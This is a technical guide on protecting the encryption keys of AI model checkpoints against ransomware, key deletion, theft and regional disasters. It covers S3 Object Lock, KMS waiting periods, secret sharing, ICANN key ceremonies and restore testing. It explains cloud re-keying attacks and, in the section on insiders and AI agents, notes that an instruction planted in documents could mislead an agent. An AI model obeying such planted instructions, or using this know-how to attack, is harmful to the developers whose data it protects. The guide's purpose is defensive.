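Many organizations protect themselves from ransomware with immutable storage, which prevents anyone from changing or deleting a file before a set date. S3's version is called Object Lock. In its governance mode, users with a special permission can lift the lock. In compliance mode nobody can, including the account's root user, and AWS says the only way to delete a file early is to delete the entire account.

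Object Lock works well against re-keying because, if an attacker overwrites a locked file, S3 stores the result as a new version and keeps the old one. An attacker can still make a locked file look deleted by adding a delete marker, so after an attack the developer should check for older versions before concluding that anything is lost.

However, the lock does not protect the key. AWS's *Object Lock considerations* warns that locked files may become unreadable if someone deletes their KMS key. The developer would then have to keep paying to store 14 TB of unreadable data until the lock expired and it could delete the data. The wrapped data keys also need locking, because an attacker could make a locked checkpoint unreadable by deleting them.

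#### Changing a file's key in place

Since January 2026, S3 has been able to change the key on a stored file without rewriting it. AWS's *Change the server-side encryption type of Amazon S3 objects* (2026) presents this as a way to meet compliance rules. The change usually takes milliseconds, whatever the file's size, and one batch job can cover billions of files. An intruder with the right permissions could presumably use it to re-key an archive far faster than Codefinger could, although nobody has reported such an attack.

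AWS's *Updating server-side encryption for existing data* describes two restrictions that limit the danger. S3 blocks key changes on locked files. By default, it also accepts only KMS keys from the account that owns the bucket, so the victim can usually cancel the deletion of an ordinary key used in this way.

Such a change would be easy to miss because it preserves the file's modification date and checksum, and reads keep working until the attacker disables the new key. The daily unwrapping test recommended for archives would not detect the change either, since it checks only the developer's own wrapping keys. The developer should therefore also compare the key identifier that S3 returns for each file with the expected one. For 40 checkpoints of 5,000 pieces each, this takes 200,000 small requests and costs well under a dollar.

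### Where waiting periods fall short

Waiting periods help if the attacker deletes an ordinary cloud key and the victim still controls the account that holds it, but the Storm-0501 case doesn't show that they solve the whole problem.

Protections against key deletion don't help if the provider never had the key, as with Codefinger. They also may not help if the key is in the attacker's account or tenant, because the victim has no right to cancel its deletion. Datadog describes how an attacker could encrypt a victim's Azure storage with such a key, and concludes that the victim could not recover it without paying. The provider might intervene, but a developer shouldn't plan on it.

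An intruder can also avoid the waiting period, for example by removing imported key material or purging a key from an Azure vault that lacks purge protection.

An intruder who keeps administrator rights can switch off the alarms and take away other people's right to cancel a deletion. While the defenders still have that right, they can keep a key from being deleted by cancelling each request, because on AWS every new request starts a new waiting period of at least seven days. Once they lose it, they have to regain control of the account before the waiting period ends. Storm-0501's back door shows why this may take longer than resetting a few passwords. If the developer needs one day to notice the attack and ten to remove the intruder, a 7-day period ends four days too early, while a 30-day period leaves 19 days to spare.

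### What each defense stops

| Defense | Destroying the developer's key | Blocking access to it | Re-keying the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate account for wrapping keys | Stops an intruder who controls only the storage or training account | Stops the same intruder | No effect |
| Limits that no administrator can lift alone | Can forbid deletion or keep a deleted key recoverable | Can forbid changes to the key's policy | File locks preserve the readable version |
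| Ban on unapproved keys | No effect | No effect | Stops misuse of the cloud's encryption features |
| Second copy under an independent key and identity system | Leaves a readable copy | Leaves a readable copy | Leaves a readable copy, if the intruder can't overwrite it |
| Human approval of administrative requests | Stops a lone insider or an AI agent | Stops them if policy changes also need approval | Stops them if overwriting archives also needs approval |

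#### A separate account for keys

Wrapping keys should be kept in an account that holds nothing else. Training jobs can use a wrapping key to unwrap a data key, but neither they nor the storage administrators can delete a wrapping key or change its policy. This also makes theft harder, because someone who takes over the storage account gets only ciphertext and can't give themselves permission to use the wrapping key.

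The separation fails if one administrator controls both accounts, or if an intruder can reach both through the same identity provider. On AWS, the organization's management account is another weak point because it can change the rules for all the other accounts. Few people should have access to it, and they should not use it for everyday work.

#### Limits that one administrator can't lift

Storm-0501 could remove some of its victim's protections because administrators had permission to remove them. On Azure, for example, an administrator can delete a time-based immutability policy until someone locks it. Once it is locked, nobody can remove it or shorten its period. Administrators likewise can't override purge protection or S3's compliance mode. Resource locks and S3's governance mode mainly prevent accidents, because an administrator with enough permissions can lift them.

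A firm lock can cause trouble if the developer accidentally sets it for too long. One solution is to lock an archived checkpoint for 90 days and extend the lock every 30 days. If an extension fails, the developer still has 60 days to fix it before the lock expires. The developer can lock a model's files even though a court might later order the model destroyed, because destroying every key that opens the weights would still make them unreadable.

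Someone must be able to change organization-wide rules, such as a ban on deleting archive keys. The developer can ensure that any change takes two people by giving one the password to the controlling account and the other its hardware token. This works only if no other account or automated tool can change the rules.

#### Bans on unapproved keys

A developer that doesn't use customer-supplied keys should forbid them throughout the organization instead of relying on AWS's new default. AWS publishes a policy for this that applies to the storage itself, no matter who makes the request. Trend Micro recommends similar rules against KMS keys with imported material and keys in external stores. A developer that uses such keys for its own checkpoints needs to exempt each one, or the ban would block its restores.

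Listing the keys that may encrypt checkpoints and rejecting all others is stricter and often simpler. The security team should also get an alert when someone tries to use an unlisted key. Elastic's *AWS S3 Object Encryption Using External KMS Key* is a ready-made rule that detects files being copied and encrypted with a key from another account. It runs every five minutes, so it can detect an attack in progress but may be too late to save the first files.

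None of this stops an attacker who encrypts files on another machine and uploads them, as BlackCat did. The storage service handles this as an ordinary upload, and since checkpoints are already encrypted, the new contents look as random as the old. To guard against this, the developer needs locked versions or a second copy.

#### A second copy under independent control

A second copy of the checkpoint protects against all three kinds of attack, but only if the intruder can't reach it with the same credentials. The copy needs its own wrapping key, in an account with different administrators and a different identity provider. Neither environment should trust sign-ins from the other or synchronize passwords with it. After Storm-0501's attacks, Microsoft similarly recommended that the most powerful cloud accounts have no ties to an organization's own Windows network.

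Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance each year of gaining full control of the main environment, and then a probability q of also taking over the second. The yearly chance of losing both copies is 0.02 × q. If q is 2%, this is 0.04%. If a shared identity provider raises q to 25%, the chance is 0.5%, more than twelve times as high. If the same administrators control both environments, q is close to 100% and the second copy adds almost no protection against this intruder.

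The second copy also gives thieves another target. If each environment has an independent 2% chance of being breached, the chance that at least one is breached is about 4%, so the second environment needs security as strong as the first.

The main environment should not be able to delete or overwrite anything in the second environment. The second environment can fetch new checkpoints itself, using read-only access to the first, and lock them on arrival. It also needs the data keys, which the training job can wrap under a public key from the second environment so that the job cannot unwrap the copies stored there. The second environment should then test that each checkpoint decrypts, since an intruder in the first could have supplied a useless key or a checkpoint re-encrypted under a different key.

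The developer has to do this only once for an archived checkpoint, but regularly for a live run. Copying 14 TB over a 10-gigabit connection takes about three hours, so with a daily copy, an attack on the main environment would destroy at most about 27 hours of training, or $810,000 on the cluster in the running example. Without a second copy, an attack on day 60 could cost the full $43.2 million. The developer should keep several generations of copies, because an intruder may have been corrupting new checkpoints for days before anyone notices.

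#### Insiders and AI agents

An employee with administrative rights doesn't have to steal credentials and may know where the second copy is, so no one should have administrative rights in both environments. When somebody leaves or changes jobs, the administrators of each environment should remove that person's access to it without waiting for the other team.

Accounts used by software need the same care. Storm-0501 gained control of a tenant through a non-human account, and the Storm-3168 attacks also used compromised software identities. AI agents add more such accounts. Clark notes that servers running tools like Langflow often hold cloud credentials, so an intruder who takes over an agent's server may gain the agent's access.

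According to AWS, replacing long-lived credentials with short-lived ones is the most valuable protection against common attacks on its customers. A stolen credential then works for less time, but deleting a key takes only one request, so even a 15-minute credential is dangerous if it allows key deletion. Agents should not have permission to delete keys. An agent that thinks a key should be deleted can prepare the request for a person to approve through a system that the agent can't access. A second agent is a poor substitute for that person, especially if it runs on the same model and reads the same documents, because an instruction planted in those documents could mislead both agents.

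## Backing up key material across regions without widening exposure

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit two of Amazon's data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, the strikes simultaneously disabled two of the UAE region's three availability zones, which are separate sites meant to back each other up. Bahrain lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. On 15 September, AWS announced that it could not restore data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, reports that most customers had moved elsewhere by then, using backups if they had them.

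The public accounts don't mention encryption keys, so it is unclear whether any customer lost one. AWS's *Durability protection*, in the edition for its Chinese regions, describes spare HSMs kept offline in safes at several independent locations, so AWS can recover a region's keys even after losing every online HSM. If the Gulf regions had the same protection and the safes were out of range, their keys probably survived.

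A surviving key would have been of little use while its region was offline. 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai* reports that, on the day of the strikes, AWS advised customers to recover from remote backups in other regions, "ideally in Europe". If a developer had copied its checkpoints from Bahrain to Frankfurt but wrapped their data keys only under an ordinary Bahrain key, the files in Frankfurt would have been intact but unreadable, probably from April onward. AWS does not plan another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

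To read those files, the developer would have needed a replica of the wrapping key in Frankfurt, or a second copy of each data key, wrapped under a different key there. It would also have needed a role and an access policy in Frankfurt that let the restore job use the key. All of this had to be in place before the strikes.

Each extra copy of a key makes it less likely that the developer will lose every copy, but also more likely that a thief will get one. Some designs reduce both risks by splitting the key so that a thief would need several pieces, but they make restores slower and dependent on people in different places.

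### Five ways to keep a key recoverable

#### Multi-Region keys

AWS normally keeps key material in the region where it was created, but for multi-Region keys it copies the material from an HSM in one region to an HSM in another. The developer creates a multi-Region key, requests a replica in the second region, and copies the checkpoint files there with their wrapped data keys. A restore job in the second region can then unwrap those data keys through the local KMS. AWS can't convert an ordinary key into a multi-Region one, so a developer with an ordinary key has to create a new key and re-wrap the data keys with it.

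Each copy of the key has its own access policy, and anyone allowed by either policy can decrypt the checkpoints. A thief who has the encrypted files therefore needs access to only one copy, and will look for the one with the looser policy. Whoever creates a replica also sets its policy, so an intruder with permission to create replicas could put one in an unmonitored region and grant themselves access to it. An organization-wide policy should limit which regions may hold replicas.

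AWS copies keys only within a partition, a group of regions with its own accounts and identity system. China, the US government regions and the European Sovereign Cloud are separate partitions, so an operator could replicate a key from Bahrain to Frankfurt but not to the European Sovereign Cloud.

#### Two unrelated wrapping keys

While the training software has the plain data key in memory, it can send that key to the KMS in each of two regions to be wrapped under unrelated keys. It stores both wrapped copies beside every copy of the files, and a restore needs only one of the wrapped copies.

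A thief also needs the use of only one wrapping key, so exposure is about the same as with a multi-Region key. The advantage is that each key has its own material, so if somebody deletes the first key, or the developer has to retire it after a break-in, the second still works. The two keys can also belong to different partitions or different cloud providers.

The training job needs permission to wrap data keys with the second region's key, but not to unwrap them. Someone who steals the job's credentials then can't use that key to decrypt checkpoints. The drawback is having to track both wrapped copies of each checkpoint's data key, because a missing second copy can go unnoticed until the first region fails. A daily job can count the copies and report any checkpoint that has only one.

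#### Imported key material with an offline original

The developer generates the key in its own HSM and marks it as extractable, because otherwise the key could not leave the device. Thales' *AWS Key Management Services* includes this setting in its instructions. The developer's HSM encrypts the key with a public key from AWS, and the AWS HSM that holds the matching private key decrypts it. The developer keeps the original key offline. AWS recommends storing the KMS key's identifier and the material's identifier with it, so that staff can still match the material to its KMS key years later.

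To decrypt a checkpoint, a thief needs either the original key material or permission to use the key in the cloud. Extractable keys need more care than ordinary HSM keys because an operator who can export one to AWS may also be able to export it to someone else.

The original key material is of limited use in a regional disaster because a new KMS key with the same material can't unwrap the old data keys. An owner whose single-Region key was in Bahrain would have had the material but no suitable KMS key to import it into. The owner could have avoided this by creating a multi-Region key and importing the material in both regions, or by also wrapping the data keys directly with the offline key, outside AWS.

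#### HSM backups tied to a trust domain

Organizations that run their own HSMs usually back up the keys in encrypted form. The HSM encrypts its keys so that only devices in the same trust domain, meaning those set up with the same secret credential, can load them.

ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's naming system, uses this method for one of the internet's most important keys. ICANN's *2024 Hardware Security Module Replacement* (2024) explains that its new Thales HSMs can be backed up only to a dedicated backup HSM. Operators need the domain credential for the encrypted transfer and another credential to access the key. A thief would need the backup device and enough of both credentials. ICANN could not use the backup either if it lost the domain credential.

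The old devices kept authorization and backup encryption separate, but the new ones use one domain key for both, so the credentials for ICANN's two sites are identical. ICANN accepted this because each holder's credentials are in a safe-deposit box at one site, and the holder has the key only to that box.

AWS protects its KMS in a similar way. It keeps offline HSMs, which belong to the same domains as the online ones, in safes. A security officer and a KMS operator from separate teams are both needed to open a safe, and a quorum of operators is needed to use its contents.

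#### Azure's security domain

Microsoft runs each Azure Managed HSM instance as three HSM partitions in separate racks of a single datacenter, possibly all in one building. This protects against a failed power supply but not against a drone strike. To protect against larger failures, the customer can rebuild the instance from backups or pay to extend it to a second region.

When a developer adds a second region, Azure automatically copies keys and roles to it, so anyone who can use a key in one region can use it in the other. Changes take up to six minutes to arrive. If the first region fails before a new wrapping key has been copied, a training run that is already saving under that key could lose it, so the developer should wait six minutes before using a new key.

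Rebuilding depends on the security domain, an encrypted file that holds the credentials needed to recreate the instance. The customer supplies several public keys when it sets up the instance, and a chosen number of the matching private keys can decrypt the file. Microsoft recommends at least three holders and separate locations for their keys. The file includes only the instance's first backup, so keys created later need a newer full backup. Recovery then takes four steps:

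1. The customer creates a new Managed HSM in another region.
2. It puts the new instance into recovery mode and uploads the security domain, using a quorum of the private keys.
3. It takes a backup of the new instance, which Azure requires before any restore.
4. It restores the latest full backup from the old instance and points its software to the new address.

Azure doesn't schedule these backups, so the developer needs its own scheduler. Microsoft has no way to recover a lost security domain.

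| Mechanism | What a thief needs besides the encrypted files | What a restore elsewhere needs |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Region key | Permission to use any one copy of the key | A replica made in advance |
| Two unrelated wrapping keys | Permission to unwrap with either key | The data key's second wrapped copy |
| Imported material | The original, or permission to use the key in the cloud | The original, and a working region with the same KMS key |
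| HSM backup in a trust domain | The backup and enough credentials, or access to a live HSM | The backup, the credentials and a compatible HSM |
| Azure security domain | A full backup, the domain file and a quorum of private keys, or access to the live instance | The backup, the file, the quorum and a new instance |

### Splitting a key among several holders

For archived checkpoints, a developer can add a recovery key that it expects never to use. The developer generates a key pair offline, keeps the private half offline, and gives the public half to the software that saves checkpoints. The software then wraps one copy of each data key under the public half and another under the ordinary wrapping key. The key pair should use a quantum-resistant algorithm.

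A single holder of the private key could lose or steal it. The developer can instead split the key using a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while a line through only one point could cross the vertical axis anywhere.

Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. All arithmetic is modulo 13, which means that only the remainder after dividing by 13 counts. The dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and gets the line

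f(x) = 5 + 3x (mod 13).

The holders receive the points f(1) = 8, f(2) = 11 and f(3) = 14, which is 1 modulo 13. If the first and second holders combine their points, they compute the slope as 11 − 8 = 3, then step back from x = 1 to x = 0 and get 8 − 3 = 5. The second and third holders get a slope of 1 − 11 = −10, which is 3 modulo 13, and also arrive at 5.

A thief with only the first share knows that f(1) = 8. The slope would be 8 if the secret were 0, and 9 if the secret were 12, since 12 + 9 = 21, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 13. Every possible secret fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose the slope at random, so the thief learns nothing about the secret from the share.

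To require three holders, the dealer uses a curve with an x² term. In general, a k-of-n scheme needs a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real schemes either use a number range large enough for a 256-bit key or split the key byte by byte.

The basic scheme has two weaknesses. A damaged or false share produces a wrong key without raising an error, so the developer needs a known test value to check the key against. Also, whoever combines the shares has the whole key on one machine. Some HSMs avoid this by keeping the key inside and requiring a quorum of credentials before they use it, but then the organization needs a surviving HSM as well as a quorum.

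An automated job could also split each data key into three shares, any two of which can rebuild it, and have a different KMS wrap each share. A thief would then need access to two of the KMSs to get the key, and a restore would still work if one were down.

### Comparing loss and exposure

Suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing a share and a 2% chance of having it stolen over the same period, and that all these events are independent. The key is lost when fewer than k shares remain, and exposed when a thief has k of them. With a 2-of-3 split, the developer loses the key if two or three shares go missing:

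3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.73%.

The same formula with 0.02 in place of 0.05 gives the exposure, because a thief also needs two shares.

| Design | Chance of loss | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 5% | 2% |
| Two full copies | 0.25% | 3.96% |
| 3-of-3 split | 14.3% | 0.0008% |
| 2-of-3 split | 0.73% | 0.12% |
| 3-of-5 split | 0.12% | 0.008% |

A second full copy cuts the risk of loss twentyfold but nearly doubles the exposure. Requiring all three holders reduces exposure but makes loss almost three times as likely as with a single copy. Both 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 carry less risk of loss and exposure than a single copy. Going from three holders to five reduces risk further but adds two more people to train, contact and replace.

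#### When holders fail together

The risks to real holders aren't independent. If all the shares are in one building with a 1% chance of burning down, the risk of loss rises to 1.7% for 2-of-3 and 1.1% for 3-of-5. If one administrator can access every share and there is a 0.5% chance that somebody corrupts or impersonates that person, the risk of exposure rises to about 0.6% for 2-of-3 and 0.5% for 3-of-5. The 3-of-5 risk is then about 65 times the figure in the table, and the two extra shares add very little protection.

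In a k-of-n scheme, holders who have something in common, such as a building, should together hold at most k − 1 shares, or a thief could get the key from that group alone. They should also hold at most n − k shares, or losing the group would destroy the key. This means at most one share per building for 2-of-3 and two for 3-of-5.

Keeping key holders in separate buildings is the easy part. The Gulf strikes hit two cloud regions in different countries during the same days, so a developer that had paired Bahrain with the UAE would have had trouble in both. It also matters who employs the holders, because a bankruptcy, court order or mass resignation can affect every holder on one payroll.

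Devices of the same model can also fail together. From 2010, ICANN used four HSMs whose built-in batteries were expected to last ten years. ICANN's *Replacement of Root KSK Hardware Security Modules* (2015) noted that all four batteries could fail around the same time because the units had similar production dates. When ICANN bought four replacements, it had the manufacturer supply units with different manufacture dates and batteries from different production runs.

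### How the internet's root key is protected

The directory that turns internet names into addresses starts from a short master list, the root zone. ICANN holds a key signing key, which signs the keys used to sign this list, and software relies on it to check those signatures. ICANN could not produce new signatures if it lost the key, and a thief who took it could forge them. The key is used for signing, not encryption, so the comparison with checkpoints is imperfect, but ICANN publishes far more about its methods than any AI developer does.

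ICANN keeps the key in HSMs at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. About four times a year, staff and outside volunteers meet at one of them for a key ceremony, a scripted and filmed session in which they open the safes and use the key. Each site has seven of these volunteers, called cryptographic officers, and any three can take part in using the key. Another seven people hold what is needed for disaster recovery, and five of them must cooperate to carry it out.

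Under the assumptions in the table, a 3-of-7 rule has a 0.0006% chance of loss and a 0.026% chance of exposure. A 5-of-7 rule raises the chance of loss to 0.38% but lowers the chance of exposure to around one in 15 million. The lower threshold suits the key that ICANN needs every quarter, and the higher one suits a key used only as a last resort.

#### The jammed safe

ICANN had planned its 40th root key signing ceremony for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo, but the day before, staff found a fault that kept them out of a safe holding material for the ceremony. IANA, the ICANN unit that manages the root zone, said in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that the fault did not threaten the contents and that the ceremony could move to Virginia if necessary. A locksmith spent two working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). The ceremony began at 01:00 UTC on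 16 February, a little over three days late (IANA, *Root KSK Ceremony 40*, 2020). In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, Davies (2020) told participants that it was the first ceremony in ten years that ICANN had to reschedule.

The delay did no harm because ICANN had about six weeks to spare before the quarter beginning in April, which the ceremony's signatures were meant to cover. An AI developer with a stalled training run would not have that slack, and on the cluster in the running example, those three days would have cost more than $2.2 million. A quorum of people and safes is therefore a good last resort for an archive, but a live run needs a second wrapping key that software can reach in seconds.

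#### The pandemic ceremony

Two months later, travel restrictions kept the volunteers away. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four of them sent their safe-deposit keys to staff, who stood in for them. The ceremony produced nine months of signatures instead of three, so that nobody would have to repeat the arrangement soon. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) reports that in-person ceremonies returned to normal only in 2022.

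This kept the internet's names working, but it meant that one organization's staff temporarily held enough volunteers' keys to meet the threshold of three. The filming and the published script partly made up for that. A developer should decide in advance who may stand in for an absent holder, and make sure no one person can stand in for enough holders to reach the threshold.

### The election nobody could count

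The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the main professional body for cryptographers, lost the result of its 2025 election because one of three trustees irretrievably lost a private key. Each trustee held part of the key needed to decrypt the tally, and the voting system required all three parts. *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the statement in which the association called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake."

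The association wanted to ensure that two trustees couldn't collude to read votes or learn the result early. On the figures above, its 3-of-3 rule left almost no chance of that but a 14% chance of losing the result. Voting had closed on 16 November, and the election page published by IACR (2025) shows a second run from 21 November to 20 December, so the lost key delayed the end of voting by about five weeks. According to NDTV's *World's top crypto experts lose key to their own election*, the trustee resigned and future elections will need only two of the three keys.

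Members could vote again, but a developer that lost the only key to an archived model would have to retrain it. Expertise in cryptography evidently didn't prevent the mistake, so a recovery plan should assume that even a competent, careful holder will sometimes lose a share.

### Setting up a recovery key

#### The ceremony

A developer needs a record of the key ceremony that will convince people years later that nobody copied the key, though it doesn't need an audience like ICANN's. The ceremony for a 3-of-5 recovery key could go as follows.

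1. The security team writes a script that lists every command, device serial number and role. Someone from another department reviews it, and everyone present follows a printed copy.
2. All five holders attend, with an operator and an independent witness. They bring no phones or laptops, and at least two cameras record the table.
3. The witness checks the seals and serial numbers of the HSMs and verifies the hash of the software on the offline computer. ICANN publishes both the software image it uses and its hash.
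4. The operator generates the key pair inside an HSM that has never been connected to a network.
5. The HSM creates the holders' credentials, or their shares if the developer plans to store the key without an HSM. Each holder checks that theirs works and seals it in a numbered bag.
6. The operator copies the key in encrypted form to a second HSM of the same trust domain. Three holders then use the second HSM to unwrap a test data key.
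7. The operator exports the public half, and everyone compares its hash with the one on the HSM's screen and signs the printout. The teams that run the training software check this hash before they install the key.
8. The operator wipes the offline computer. The holders leave separately, and two couriers take the HSMs to different sites.

The witness notes any departure from the script on the printed copy. ICANN publishes its annotated scripts along with the logs and video. A developer may prefer to keep such records internal because they describe its defenses, but the people who approve the recovery plan should read them.

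#### Choosing and replacing holders

No holder should have access to the encrypted checkpoints, because a holder with access would need only two other holders' help to decrypt them. The five holders should report to different managers and live near different sites. One or two could work outside the developer, for instance at a law firm or a nonprofit, so that the model can still be recovered if the developer collapses. It is much easier to entrust an outsider with a share than with a full copy of the key, because a share reveals nothing by itself.

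An employee who held a share may keep a copy after leaving. Deleting that person's account doesn't help, because the share works without it. The developer can bring the remaining holders together and issue new shares of the same key on a new random line. In the example above, a new slope of 6 gives the second holder f(2) = 17, which is 4 modulo 13. A thief who combines the former employee's old share, 8, with that new share, 4, computes a slope of −4 and a secret of 12 instead of 5.

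This works only if the other holders destroy their old shares. Anyone with enough old shares can still reconstruct the old key, even after the developer issues new ones. If the developer suspects that a thief has enough shares, it needs to create a new key pair, re-wrap the data keys with it, and delete every old wrapped copy it can find, though it can't recall copies that a thief already has.

Checking regularly that holders still have their shares makes losing the key less likely. If the 5% chance of losing a share is annual, a 2-of-3 scheme with quarterly checks and prompt replacements has about a 0.19% yearly chance of losing the key, compared with 0.73% if nobody checks until the end of the year. Checks reduce exposure less, because a thief can copy a share and leave the original in its bag. Issuing new shares every year or two protects better against theft.

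#### Moving before the hardware runs out

In April 2023, the manufacturer of ICANN's HSMs told customers it was leaving the business. IANA's *Root Zone KSK HSM Update* (2023) explains that ICANN could not move the key from these devices to another vendor's HSM. ICANN bought spare units and used the old hardware to generate the new key it had already planned. It never put this key into use because support for the HSMs would have ended before the key was retired. It then chose a new vendor, generated another key in 2024, and allowed until October 2026 for it to reach the world's name servers.

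ICANN switched to that key on 11 October 2026, three and a half years after the manufacturer's notice. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) says that ICANN will revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 and was looking into reports of some affected systems. Verisign, which manages another root-zone key, had the same model of HSM and had to move too. Its *Root Zone DNSSEC Operational Update* (2025) says that it planned to keep publishing its previous key for longer than usual in case it had to go back.

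A developer can move faster than ICANN because it doesn't have to wait for the rest of the internet, but it can't drop its old key as ICANN will, since old checkpoints still need it. If it wraps every data key under both an ordinary KMS key and a recovery key, it can generate a new recovery key pair on the new HSMs, unwrap each data key with the KMS key, and wrap it under the new public key. The old holders don't have to meet, and the old HSMs can stay in their safes until a test restore succeeds.

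HSM certifications also expire. Many older HSMs were certified under FIPS 140-2, a US standard that FIPS 140-3 has replaced. According to ICANN's plan, the last FIPS 140-2 validations move to a historical list on 21 September 2026. Organizations may keep using these modules in existing systems, but a developer whose contracts require a current certificate should already have a replacement. The developer's key inventory should list each HSM's certificate, battery date and end of support.

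A higher certification doesn't always make a key safer from loss. ICANN moved from hardware security modules (HSMs) certified at Level 4, the top level of the old standard, to ones that were under review for Level 3 of the new standard. It saw active tamper monitoring as the main difference between Levels 3 and 4 of the new standard. This monitoring erases the key if someone opens the case, even when the HSM is switched off. It therefore needs constant power, and the long-life battery that supplies it can be a single point of failure. ICANN reasoned that it would respond to a break-in at its facilities the same way with either level.

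#### Crossing borders

Keeping a full copy of a key in a second country protects against a regional war or disaster, but courts and police in either country can then demand the key. An alternative is to split the key into three shares, keep each in a different country, and require two to rebuild it. No single government can then collect enough shares within its own borders, although it may be able to order a company based there to bring shares in from abroad.

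Some countries restrict where data may go, which makes it harder to move data between regions, according to TechTarget. A lawyer should check whether the rules cover encrypted files, key shares or both. If the files have to stay in one country, backing up the keys abroad does not remove the need for a second site in that country. Customers required to keep their data in Bahrain could not have followed AWS's advice to recover in Europe.

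### Escrow or a key that never leaves

The alternative is to keep the wrapping key only inside its HSMs and accept that it may be lost. RAND's highest security level requires something close to this. Because no copy exists outside the HSMs, staff can't leak one and a court can't order anyone to hand one over.

Few keys are stored in only one device. Even AWS's non-exportable keys leave its HSMs in encrypted form because, according to AWS, an HSM's working memory loses its contents when the device shuts down. AWS's *Data protection* puts the durability of the storage for those encrypted copies at 99.999999999%. That figure doesn't cover a customer deleting the key or a region staying offline for months, which are the cases where escrow helps.

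A developer can roughly calculate how much theft would have to cost before escrow stopped being worthwhile. Suppose the developer has a 1% chance of losing the KMS key to an archived model, and retraining would cost $43.2 million, as in the running example. Without escrow, the expected loss is $432,000. Escrow removes most of that loss but adds a new way to steal the key.

| Escrow design | Expected loss avoided | Added chance of theft | Worthwhile if theft would cost less than |
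|---|---|---|---|
| One full copy | $410,000 | 2% | $20.5 million |
| 2-of-3 split | $429,000 | 0.12% | $360 million |
| 3-of-5 split | $431,500 | 0.008% | $5.6 billion |
| 3-of-5 split, with a 0.5% chance that one thief gets every share | $431,500 | 0.51% | $85 million |

If only one key thief in ten could also get the encrypted files, each limit would be ten times higher. But the holders' independence matters a lot, as the last row shows. A 3-of-5 scheme run by one administrator is a worse choice than a 2-of-3 scheme whose holders are independent.

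A well-run 3-of-5 escrow is clearly worth having for a model whose theft would mainly cost the developer some revenue. If a stolen model could help a hostile state build weapons, the harm could exceed $5.6 billion, and a developer might reasonably refuse any escrow. It could still keep a second copy of the weights under an unrelated key in another HSM, which RAND's rule allows. However, if each copy has the 5% and 2% risks assumed above, the result is the same as with two full copies of one key. The second copy is the better choice only if the developer can guard another HSM more tightly than it can guard three of five people.

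## Testing recovery and responding to a lost or threatened key

Replica keys, escrow shares and second copies can stop working long before anyone needs them. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's 2024 *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* advises owners to make restore tests part of their regular monitoring. Encrypted checkpoints need more than one kind of test, because a test that is practical to run every day leaves out most of the restore.

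### Tests of a restore

| Test | What it proves | What it misses | Plaintext it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test file under every wrapping key, daily | The key exists, is enabled and answers requests | Damaged checkpoints, missing wrapped data keys, the restore job's own permissions | The test file |
| Full restore in another region with the first region's KMS blocked, quarterly | This checkpoint opens without the first region | Faults in checkpoints the team did not pick | Up to 14 TB |
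| Rebuild from escrow by the actual holders, yearly | The people, shares and instructions still work | Whether the holders could meet in a real disaster | One data key, or the recovery key itself if the holders combine shares outside an HSM |

#### The daily test file

The daily unwrapping test described earlier needs a test file for each wrapping key in each region, or for each key version on Google Cloud. The team should write each file once and never re-wrap it, because if a job makes a new test file every day, the test covers only the newest key version.

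A reasonable standard is that every key has passed its test within the past 24 hours and that someone is alerted within 15 minutes of a failure. Once a month, someone should make a test fail on purpose, for example by sending the wrong label, and time the response.

The test job has its own narrow permissions, so it can pass even when the real restore job is denied access. Once a week, the real restore job should unwrap a real data key and decrypt one piece of a real checkpoint. If the checkpoint is split into 5,000 pieces, this exposes about 2.8 GB of its 14 TB. Sampling more pieces is a poor substitute for a full restore, because a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of the pieces but only a 6% chance of catching a single bad piece.

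#### The full restore

For this test, a network rule stops the test machines from reaching the first region's KMS. That is safer than disabling the real key, which could interrupt other work. The rule should also block the first region's identity service and secrets store, or the restore may succeed only because those services are still running.

With 40 archived models, restoring a different ten each quarter covers all of them in a year. A single quarter's sample is weak evidence about the rest. If two of the 40 are unreadable, ten restores chosen at random will miss both 56% of the time.

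A machine can check an archived checkpoint by decrypting, hashing and discarding one piece at a time, so it never holds the whole decrypted model. This check doesn't show that current software can still load the model, so at least once a quarter the team should restore and fully load it on machines as secure as the training cluster, then wipe those machines.

For a live run, the test should end by resuming training from the restored checkpoint. *SOLAR* (2026) offers a strict standard. It describes a training system that rolls back after failures, restoring the weights, the optimizer state, the learning-rate schedule (how the size of each training step changes over time), the mixed-precision settings, each worker's random-number state and the position in the training data. After a deliberately caused failure, the restored run matched the reference run to within 3 × 10⁻⁷ and read identical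 training samples. Those models had at most 1 billion parameters, and a larger cluster may not repeat its own results so closely. A developer can restart twice from the same checkpoint on its own cluster and use the gap between the two runs as its tolerance.

The test should also include older checkpoints from the live run, because training may need to restart from one of them. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, reports saving a checkpoint about every 250 steps. While pretraining its 375-billion-parameter model, the team had to go back past the latest checkpoint 40 times, mostly after sudden jumps in the training loss. The deepest rollback was 4,217 steps, or about 17 checkpoints.

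Recovery time should be measured from the first alert to the first correct training step or, for an archive, to the last matching hash. Timing only from the start of the download leaves out the time spent looking for the instructions. The restore passes if every hash matches, the logs contain no calls to the first region, and the measured time is within the recovery time objective.

#### The yearly rebuild

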